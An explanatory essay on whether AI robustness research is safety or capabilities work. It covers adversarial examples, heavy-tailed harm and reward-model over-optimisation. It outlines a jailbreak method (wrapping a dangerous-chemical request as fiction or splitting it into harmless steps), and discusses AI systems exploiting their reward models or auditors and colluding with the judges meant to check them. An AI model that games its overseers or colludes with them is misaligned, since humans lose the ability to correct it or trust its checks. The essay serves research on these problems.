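# Is Robustness Research Safety Research or Capabilities Research?

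## What robustness means and what is in dispute

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working properly when it is given unusual inputs or inputs chosen to make it fail. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer learns patterns from data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote, to produce what researchers call a model. A model can do very well on inputs that resemble the data it learned from and fail badly on others, and robustness research tries to close that gap.

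Researchers disagree about whether robustness research belongs to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Some consider it one of the field's main parts. Others argue that making a system more reliable mostly makes it more capable or easier to sell, so companies will deploy it sooner.

Whether robustness research is labelled safety research has practical consequences. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, who counts as an expert in political debate, and how the field sets its priorities. A funder with a safety budget has to decide whether a robustness project qualifies.

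### Attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately chose to make a model fail. The best-known cases are images. Pushmeet Kohli, who led work on safe and robust AI at DeepMind, described one in the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). A neural network that labels photographs with very high accuracy labels a school bus an ostrich after someone slightly alters the photograph.

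Random noise rarely does this. The attacker typically computes how changing each pixel would affect the score for a wrong label, then shifts each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises that score. Let x be the photograph, y its correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y while ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change (in one common version, the largest change to any single pixel), and ε is the maximum size allowed.

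Much of the research literature studies this problem. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) thought this focus was too narrow in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the agenda that did most to present robustness as a core part of safety. They noted that a malicious program doesn't have to look like any particular harmless program to get past a detector. Someone can likewise evade a copyright filter by rotating the image.

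Attackers can manipulate a language model by changing how they word a request. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse requests for instructions to synthesise a dangerous chemical. An attacker rewrites the request as a scene in a novel, or splits it into steps that each look harmless, and keeps trying until the chatbot answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as a robustness test in which the tester plays an ill-intentioned user under conditions close to those of real use.

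Calling a system robust means little without a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, can do and knows. In the school bus example, the attacker might want any wrong label, be able to change each pixel slightly, and have full access to the network's inner workings. The chatbot's attacker wants usable instructions, can only type messages, and sees only the replies. A defence that works in one of these settings may be useless in the other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, for instance, that developers may be able to defend a system in practice if outsiders can interact with it only through a limited number of queries.

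Three measurements recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attacker targets those 900 and flips the label on 360, clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 54%, and the attack success rate is 40%. Jailbreak studies usually report the attack success rate, because there is no single correct answer against which to score a chatbot's accuracy.

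Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the inputs that a model still gets right under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can try every change, so researchers measure accuracy under a particular attack. The result is an upper limit, because a stronger attack within the same threat model may lower it.

### Rare situations

Models also fail with no attacker present. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or displayed on a panel of lights. It also has to disregard a stop sign that a traffic officer holds upside down, or one printed on a shirt or the side of a bus. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a short preview of the agenda, adds an ambulance in front of a green light. Researchers call such scenes the long tail. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car on the road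 for long enough will keep meeting them.

The more general idea is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings will transcribe noisy ones badly, often with high confidence in its mistakes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) say that a model under distribution shift should often perform well and should flag the cases it is handling badly, so that it can act cautiously or hand over to a person.

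One standard remedy assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for any given input stays the same (p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)). Engineers can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. Amodei and colleagues point out that the estimates become extremely variable unless the two distributions are close together. They also note that nobody can test the assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail without warning.

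Meeting either of their two requirements counts as progress on distribution shift, but the two affect performance differently. A car that drives well in fog is a better car, while one that detects fog it cannot handle and pulls over drives no better than before, though it may well be safer.

### What "capabilities research" can mean

People who call robustness "capabilities research" mean different things by it, and the differences are easiest to see if we take the meanings one at a time.

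Sometimes they mean work that raises general capabilities, the abilities that help with most tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to judging how research bears on existential risk, lists accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments as examples. It calls a gain in general capabilities a capabilities externality when it is a side effect of safety work. To check for one, it proposes measuring how much a method improves its safety target, such as robust accuracy, and how it changes a stand-in for general capabilities, such as scores on Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling test. A method that improves the safety target without changing the stand-in has clearly helped safety. If both improve, the effect on safety is less clear, because a more intelligent model can avoid some failures but can also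 do more damage.

Others mean work that makes a product more useful, which includes reliability almost by definition. A bookkeeping assistant that makes half as many mistakes is more useful to its users, even if it can't do anything new. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Kohli went further and treated robustness as part of making AI work at all. The interviewers drew a comparison with bridge building, where no engineering firm has a separate department for keeping the bridge up. Hendrycks and colleagues also use bridges, but to argue that the machine learning community should hold itself to a higher standard of safety, so the comparison fits both camps and does little to settle the dispute.

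In the remaining sense, work counts as capabilities research if it brings a system's release forward. A company may hold back a finished model because it fails too often or is too easy to misuse. Research that fixes either problem can lead to an earlier release, whether or not it makes the model more intelligent.

A single result can get different answers on these tests. One example is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks generated against it. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote, says that for images this training dramatically reduces clean accuracy, so on the usual measure it lowers general capabilities. A company that sorts holiday photographs would get only the loss of accuracy. But buyers of a malware detector face people who are trying to get past it, and they may accept more mistakes on ordinary files in exchange for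 fewer successful attacks. For them, adversarial training makes the product more useful, and if fear of attack was delaying its release, the product can be released sooner.

A better filter against jailbreaks doesn't change the chatbot's reasoning, and ordinary users notice no difference except perhaps a few more refusals. But it may be the last thing a company needs before launch. In that case, it counts as capabilities work only in the sense that it brings the release forward.

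But Hendrycks also writes in the same post that adversarial examples people write by hand for text models do seem to improve general capabilities. The externalities of robustness research evidently vary, even within adversarial robustness.

The check in *X-Risk Analysis* detects only side effects on general capabilities. It would miss a product launching six months early, for example, because ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure that. The guide does discuss the worry that safety work creates a false perception of safety and leads companies to deploy sooner, but it only advises being on guard against this and does not measure the effect.

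"Safety research" is also ambiguous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The *X-Risk Analysis* test is instead whether safety improved by more than it would have by default. If an engineer hardens a malware detector purely to win customers, the work could pass this test without having the aim that Harding and Kirk-Giannini require. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about the work and still classify it differently.

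### How robustness came under the safety heading

The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues set much of the early agenda. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and listed five problems: side effects, reward hacking (a system gaming the measure of its success), oversight that takes too many resources to apply often, unsafe exploration, and robustness to distribution shift, as when a cleaning robot's habits from an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. It largely left out attackers because it treated security as a separate concern. In 2017, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small test environments, each with a performance score hidden from the software agent under test. They classed a failure as a robustness problem if the agent's visible reward matched the hidden score, and as a specification problem if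 the two differed. Their robustness problems included both distribution shift and adversaries. DeepMind's safety team added assurance as a third category in 2018. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains the three: robustness keeps a system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance lets human operators analyse and understand it, and specification aligns its behaviour with the designer's intentions. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues, including John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also worked on the 2016 paper, published an agenda with four pillars: robustness, which is resilience to adversaries, unusual situations and black swans (events outside past experience whose effects are extreme); monitoring, which detects malicious use and unexpected model behaviour; alignment, which builds models that represent and safely pursue human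 values; and systemic safety, which uses machine learning against wider risks to how people handle machine-learning systems, such as cyberattacks.

*Unsolved Problems* thus widened the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same comparison and finds that the 2016 list came closer to covering only alignment and robustness. Robustness was on all of these lists, which is a large part of why the label has lasted.

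But the lists did not all include robustness for the same reason. The 2016 paper's test was whether a design fault could cause harm, and nearly any reliability problem passes that test. The 2021 agenda was more selective, concentrating on problems where greater capabilities should be expected to reduce safety, or which looked likely to get harder during the decade. Whether robustness belongs on that agenda therefore depends partly on a prediction. If more capable models became robust without special effort, the case for including it would be much weaker under the agenda's rule.

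### The positions, and the facts they turn on

Hendrycks and colleagues hold that robustness is safety work, because rare extreme events and determined attackers can defeat systems that normally perform well. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, takes the opposing view that gains in reliability mainly bring deployment forward, which would make robustness mostly capabilities work. There are also two intermediate positions. Under the first, research counts as safety if it makes a system's worst failures rarer or milder, and as ordinary engineering if it raises average performance. Under the second, the answer depends on what the researcher makes robust. Strengthening a safeguard, such as a refusal or a monitor, would be safety work, but strengthening task competence (how well the system does the job its user gives it) often would not.

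Some of this disagreement is about words, and the distinctions above resolve much of it. The rest is about facts, such as how much robustness lowers or raises ordinary performance, where the results for images and text already seem to differ.

People also disagree about whether robustness improves on its own as models become more capable. In a 2022 post, Hendrycks judged that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness. *Safetywashing* (2024) studied whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capabilities. It found that scores on static adversarial tests, which reuse a fixed set of difficult inputs, correlated strongly with general capabilities. The correlation was much weaker for dynamic tests, where the attack adapts to the model being tested.

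One can also ask what happened in past cases. Developers worked hard to make self-driving cars and the safeguards on language models reliable, but did release come sooner, and did harm fall? Someone deciding how to spend a career or a grant also needs to know what one more researcher would contribute in an area where companies and universities already employ many.

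## The safety case from rare and extreme events

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that robustness is safety work partly because a few extreme events may do most of the damage. If so, a system can perform very well on ordinary days and still be dangerous, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to the harm it will cause.

Hendrycks and colleagues' first example is the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, creating a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Computer systems can therefore cause extreme events as well as be disrupted by them. Their next examples are the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, which even large groups of people struggled to contain. They conclude that matching human robustness won't be enough. They also expect the problem to get harder as machine-learning systems move into larger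 and more connected settings with more feedback loops.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies have commercial incentives to make systems partly robust, but they think these incentives rarely extend to events outside past experience. That seems plausible, because customers will complain about an assistant that fails every week but can't compare two assistants by how each would behave in a crisis that has never happened.

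In their agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues ask researchers to build stress tests, which are benchmarks of unusual and extreme situations, including some that people find hard. They prefer "wild" distribution shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to mild ones. Some tests could use simulated data with the same structure as real rare events. In others, a random shock would permanently change a simulated world, or the system's own outputs would alter the conditions it meets next. Hendrycks and colleagues also want tests for competent errors, in which an agent skilfully does the wrong thing. For example, a digital assistant might know how to book a flight with a credit card but pick the wrong destination. For training, they suggest finding or generating highly unusual data and building models that keep adapting after release.

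These examples include two kinds of tail event. A stop sign on the side of a bus is one of many odd road scenes, and a car that misreads it can do only limited damage. The 2008 financial crisis was a single event with enormous consequences. The claim that a few events cause most of the harm is about events like the 2008 crisis, and whether it is true depends on how harm is distributed across events.

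### How a few events can hold most of the harm

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan", describes two imaginary countries in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). In Mediocristan, quantities are thin-tailed, so if two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. In Extremistan, quantities are heavy-tailed, so if two people have $36 million between them, one of them most likely owns nearly all of it. Likewise, a terrible year has many bad events if harm is thin-tailed, but probably contains one catastrophe if harm is heavy-tailed.

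The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Let X be the harm from one event and m the smallest harm anyone counts. Then, for any x of at least m,

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

The exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as they become more harmful. Events at least ten times as harmful are a hundred times rarer if a = 2 but only ten times rarer if a = 1, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. The average harm is am/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

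What share of all harm comes from the worst fraction q of events? Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive it as follows. An event is among the worst q if its harm exceeds a threshold h for which (m/h)^a = q, so h = m·q^(−1/a). The density of the distribution is a·m^a·x^(−a−1). Multiplying this by x and integrating from h to infinity gives the contribution of those events to the average:

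a/(a − 1) · m^a · h^(1−a)

Dividing by the overall average, am/(a − 1), leaves (h/m)^(1−a). Substituting for h then gives

share of the worst q = q^(1 − 1/a)

With a = 1.16, the worst 20% of events hold 80% of the harm, which is the familiar 80/20 rule. The worst 1% hold 0.01^0.138, or about 53%. Under an exponential distribution, a common model without a heavy tail, the worst 1% would hold less than 6%. The result is very sensitive to a, as the formula shows when applied to other values:

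| Exponent a | Held by the worst 1% | Held by the worst 1 in 1,000 | Held by the worst 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.16 | 53% | 39% | 15% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% | 28% |

Suppose a system meets situations whose potential harm follows this distribution with a = 1.16, and it handles 99% of them correctly. If the 1% it gets wrong are the most dangerous ones, 53% of the potential harm remains. But if its mistakes are unrelated to how dangerous a situation is, only about 1% remains on average. So the claim that a 99% reliable system may leave half the harm in place also assumes that systems fail most often in the most dangerous situations. There is some reason to expect this, because extreme situations are scarce in training data, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

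Past averages also mislead when a is close to 1. With a = 1.16, the worst 0.1% of events cause 39% of the harm, yet more than a third of all samples of 1,000 events will include none of them. The average of such a sample will make the system look much safer than it is. Other samples will include a giant event and make the system look far worse than it is.

More data improves the estimate only slowly. Taleb and Douady ran simulations with a = 1.1, where the worst 1% of events account for 66% of the total. The average estimate of that share was 41% with samples of 1,000 and still only 61% with samples of 100 million. They recommend estimating the exponent and calculating the share from it, but the table shows how much a modest error in the exponent would change the result.

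A long calm period isn't very reassuring either. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb stresses that fatter tails make black swans more consequential, not more frequent. About 68% of outcomes from a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the average. With tails as fat as those in financial markets, that figure rises to between 75% and 95%. More outcomes fall near the average, but the rare exceptions are much larger.

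In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Hendrycks defines a black swan as a tail event (a rare event with a very large impact) that most people couldn't have predicted. A major Californian earthquake is a tail event but not a black swan, because people expect one eventually. He also uses the example of a turkey whose keepers feed and shelter it, so all of its evidence suggests that they are kind until the day they take it to slaughter.

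The textbook also shows why cost-benefit analysis is unreliable for rare, extreme events. Suppose a bet pays $15 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and costs $10,000 in the remaining one. On average it gains about $5, but if the chance of losing is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, it loses about $15. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster to within a fifth of a percentage point, so for some systems we can't calculate whether releasing them would do more good than harm.

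### Is the harm from AI errors heavy-tailed?

The 2008 crisis and COVID-19 are good evidence that extreme events happen. But neither began with a machine-learning system's mistake, so they don't show whether AI errors cause harm through rare, extreme events.

Hendrycks gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. They often arise in highly connected systems, where one failure can trigger others, and AI systems that make many of a society's decisions would form such a network. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes another mechanism, in which an AI system crosses a threshold and its behaviour changes abruptly. But Perrier cautions that knowing how a system's parameters are distributed isn't necessarily enough to know how catastrophic risks are distributed.

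We can't yet settle the matter with the incident data from 2026. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker that contains about 1,500 incidents. Malicious actors account for 567 of them, and safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems account for 314. The tracker rates severity on an ordinal scale, so an incident rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but the ratings don't show how much worse. Estimating a Pareto exponent requires amounts of harm, such as deaths or dollars.

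*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined data on autonomous vehicle incidents, of which 96% were rated negligible or minor and only three substantial. Most incidents would be mild even if harm were heavy-tailed, so we can't tell from these figures whether it is. The ratings are also only a rough proxy, taken from a field about impact on national security. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of news reports, the number of reports about each AI incident follows a heavy-tailed pattern, but that number measures press attention, which may have little to do with the amount of harm.

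*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses rise. It contrasts an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits in 2026. It concludes only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if companies make little effort to control extreme risks.

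In a more controlled study, *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight language models 10,000 factual questions and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but DeepSeek's error counts fell more slowly as severity increased. This supports part of the case for looking beyond averages, since two models with equal accuracy can differ in how bad their mistakes are.

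However, it is weak evidence for a Pareto tail because the scale stops at 4, a pure power law was not the best fit for any model, and the scores measure how wrong an answer is, not how much damage it does. The results also depend on the scale, since the ranking of the models changed considerably when Wang merged the nine levels into seven.

The heavy-tail argument is most convincing for systems that control a lot or connect to many others, and fairly weak for many everyday products. A photo organiser, for example, can do only limited harm even in the worst case. If the earlier Pareto distribution with a = 1.16 is cut off at a thousand times the smallest harm, the worst 1% of events hold about 30% of the total instead of 53%. But *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) argues that black swans can occur even when people know that events follow a power law, because the upper limit can jump. If a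 company gives a model that used to draft emails control of its payments, the model's past errors no longer show how bad the next one could be.

### Preparing for events nobody has foreseen

A more basic difficulty is that engineers can't train for an event nobody has imagined. Hendrycks concedes in the textbook that nobody can prepare specific defences against a black swan, but he replies that "unforeseen" usually means unforeseen by most people. Some financial experts predicted the 2008 crisis, and epidemiologists had warned governments about pandemics for years. Organisations can therefore identify some unknown dangers by scanning for new threats, studying near misses and red-teaming.

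Organisations can also prepare without knowing what is coming. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, the textbook's online page on the subject, advises them to build the capacity to respond, since they can't work out the full response in advance. A machine-learning system, for example, might flag unfamiliar inputs and hand over to a person, as Amodei and colleagues proposed. But Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that detectors for large images couldn't reliably recognise random noise as abnormal if they hadn't seen that kind of noise before. Hendrycks added in a 2022 post that even perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs wouldn't come close to solving the problem. So the research is unlikely to happen merely as a by-product of making models more accurate.

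Stress tests on known rare cases may not show how a system would handle unknown ones. Somebody has already foreseen any case in a benchmark, so developers can train on similar cases, and a rising score may reflect only familiarity with them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can arise even in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely or how valuable outcomes are. Test writers who share that misjudgement may leave out the cases that matter.

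In a related test, Wang used models' errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors they would make on hard ones. The forecast came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only four of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. It was somewhat better at ranking the models, with a correlation of 0.44 between predicted and actual numbers. Stress tests may likewise help a buyer choose the more robust of two systems without showing how often either will fail badly. A benchmark deliberately includes far more rare cases than a system would normally meet, so a 5% failure rate on the benchmark doesn't mean the system will fail 5% of the time in use.

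A better check would be to keep whole categories of strange events out of training and development, then see whether progress on the familiar categories carries over to them. This would show whether stress tests measure something general or developers have only fixed the cases on their list. The check would still cover only categories that somebody thought of, but it would be much better evidence about unforeseen events than a higher score on a published benchmark. An automated search for failures might also help, because it can find mistakes that no test writer had in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that building systems to withstand attackers may also help with accidents that nobody is to blame for.

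Defenders of this research argue that it shouldn't wait for better data. Hendrycks argues that under heavy tails, most new observations come from the ordinary part of the distribution and reveal almost nothing about the extremes, so waiting for more information can mean waiting until it is too late. He gives the example of governments that ignored warnings about pandemics and then all tried to buy protective equipment at the same time. AI is also new, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none is possible. And if precautions work, people may decide that they were never needed.

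These are good reasons to prepare before there is proof, but they apply to almost any imaginable disaster, so they don't help a funder choose between precautions. The textbook also recommends giving AI systems no more power than their tasks require, keeping especially powerful ones relatively isolated, and not releasing new systems widely too soon. Each limits the damage from an unforeseen failure even if the system is no more robust. A funder who accepts everything Hendrycks says about black swans could reasonably fund these precautions instead of robustness research.

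## The safety case from attackers and optimisers

Another argument for counting robustness as safety work, which doesn't depend on how harm is distributed, is that developers often rely on one model to judge another. For example, a reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and a monitor may later check its actions for signs of danger. Any judge that learned from examples will make some mistakes. Jailbreakers may look for those mistakes deliberately, but training a system to score well with the judge can also uncover them without anyone intending it.

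Hendrycks and Woodside gave a version of this argument in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. Suppose developers want an AI system to act on human values. They can't ask people about every possible action, so they train a model to predict what people would say, and use it as a proxy for those values. They then train a second AI system to find actions that the proxy scores highly. Because the proxy learned from limited data, it overrates some actions that people would reject. Training pushes the second system towards the highest-scoring actions, even if people would reject them. But if developers can make the proxy's errors hard enough to find, the easiest way to get a high score is to do what people want.

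High average accuracy doesn't prevent an optimiser from finding a model's errors. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one answer in 10,000 and scores the rest correctly. Someone who checks 100 random answers has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But a chatbot that writes 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of keeping an overrated answer.

The argument from rare events needed a separate reason to expect failures in the worst places. Optimisation provides part of that reason, since it steers towards the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes aren't necessarily dangerous, and much of the later disagreement is about whether they are.

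### Main systems and helpers

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, written for the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, Gleave and McLean (2023) applied this reasoning to plans for aligning advanced AI. They point out that most such plans involve a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which developers use to train or check it. They worry most about the helpers, because developers may end up with a misaligned main system if it can exploit a helper's flaws, whereas an aligned main system that outsiders can trick isn't necessarily dangerous.

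They rated several plans by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. Ability depends on the main system's computing power and the information it has about the helper, which could range from a rough idea of the helper's tests to its full source code. Incentive is greatest when the main system is trained to increase the helper's score.

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
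|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification, where a model consults copies of itself and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

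These ratings are subjective, but the reasons behind them are informative. A system that copies human demonstrations gains nothing by fooling a judge, though its performance plateaus at around human level. An auditing tool seems safer than a reward model because it doesn't score the system during training. But a company is unlikely to scrap an expensive model over one failed audit. It will probably adjust the training and run the audit again, and each attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes without being any safer.

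Gleave and McLean are more enthusiastic about what they call fault-tolerant alignment than about work on robustness itself. Fault-tolerant alignment means designing alignment plans to work even when their helper systems are vulnerable. For example, developers could prevent the main system from querying its auditors, or use several very different auditors and treat an alarm from any one of them as a warning. They prefer this approach partly because few people work on it, whereas adversarial robustness has received a lot of attention with only modest progress.

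The argument also doesn't support making every system robust. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted in a comment on the essay that people could exploit a main system's weaknesses, for instance by tricking it into revealing that it had broken into a server. Gleave agreed that such weaknesses can be desirable, though bad actors could exploit them too.

Hendrycks and Woodside list a more radical objection, that two intelligent systems able to reason about each other will collude. A robust judge would be no protection if it cooperated with the system it was supposed to judge.

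### Measuring over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of training against a learned judge. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually modelled as 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))), where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for the two answers. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

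Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

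They used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling has the language model write n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to make it more likely to write answers the proxy scores highly.

They measured how far either method had moved from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the optimised model, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the optimised and original models give to an answer. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000.

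Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α is the early rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. By d = α/β the gain is gone, and further optimisation makes the answers worse than at the start, even though the proxy's scores may still be rising. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e times that distance.

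Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it on larger values, up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. As they grew, β fell smoothly, which Gao and colleagues interpret as an improvement in robustness. If β halves and α stays the same, the best-of-n peak is twice as high and occurs twice as far from the initial policy. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

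Language model size mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about whether more capable systems exploit their judges more.

These results make it harder to separate safety from capabilities. A larger reward model was more robust and also led to better answers, so a company that cared only about its product would still want one.

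The experiment also had no clever adversary. Best-of-n sampling only picks from a list of answers, and the gold score still fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the proxy scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could hold in its training data but not for extremely long answers. That is closer to distribution shift than to an attack. Gao and colleagues say their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warn that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

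The experiment also doesn't cover mistakes by human raters, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted the human ratings perfectly would have had the same problem.

### What later experiments found

One response is to remove the separate reward model, as direct preference optimisation and related methods do by training the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. Greenblatt suggested in 2023 that this should completely resolve the robustness concern with ordinary RLHF, while Gleave suspected that the problem would remain in a less visible form.

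The evidence so far favours Gleave. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers, so it relied on another fallible judge. Still, training without a separate reward model isn't enough to avoid the problem.

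Developers can also combine several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this helps reduce overoptimization. Gleave and McLean warn against relying on it too much, because an input that fools one model often fools others.

Collecting more data in advance helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on how much true reward a system can gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Leaving out constants, the gain grows as

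√min(log M, K)

So once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. Log M alone did almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the rapidly diminishing returns. They haven't yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a chatbot. Their theory also assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without learning from earlier comparisons, so it doesn't cover developers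 who collect new data as errors appear.

### Can developers retrain the judge as errors appear?

Greenblatt's main objection to Gleave and McLean was that developers can correct the reward model as exploits appear. If a chatbot starts exploiting its reward model, the bad answers will show up in the next batch that people rate. People mark them down, developers retrain the reward model, and that exploit stops working. The reward model only has to be right about the sort of answers the chatbot is currently giving, not about every possible answer. On this view, poor robustness means that developers need more human ratings, and Greenblatt thought that larger models were already learning more from each rating.

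The approach does require people the chatbot can't fool, as Greenblatt acknowledged. He also thought that failures would be fairly harmless where no single mistake does much damage. A chatbot that exploits its reward model is a worse product, so companies should have good commercial reasons to fix the problem. They should also notice it early, because a model doesn't have to be very clever to exploit its reward model.

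Gleave accepted part of this but doubted that people could supply ratings quickly enough. A modest number of corrections may be enough if the reward model generalises from each one, but the number could grow exponentially if people have to correct nearly every exploit separately. He pointed out that models remain vulnerable after any practical amount of adversarial training, which corrects errors in much the same way. He expected the shortage of ratings to be worst when developers want a system to learn superhuman skills, since that would take much more training than bringing out abilities the model already has.

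Gao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much retraining should help. If developers split the total distance d into k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adding up the gains gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues hadn't checked.

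Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new proxy and optimised a small language model against it. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, and training each proxy on all the data collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method they tested.

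This mostly supports Greenblatt's view for chatbots. The models were small, though, and the gold model, unlike a person, was never tired or misled.

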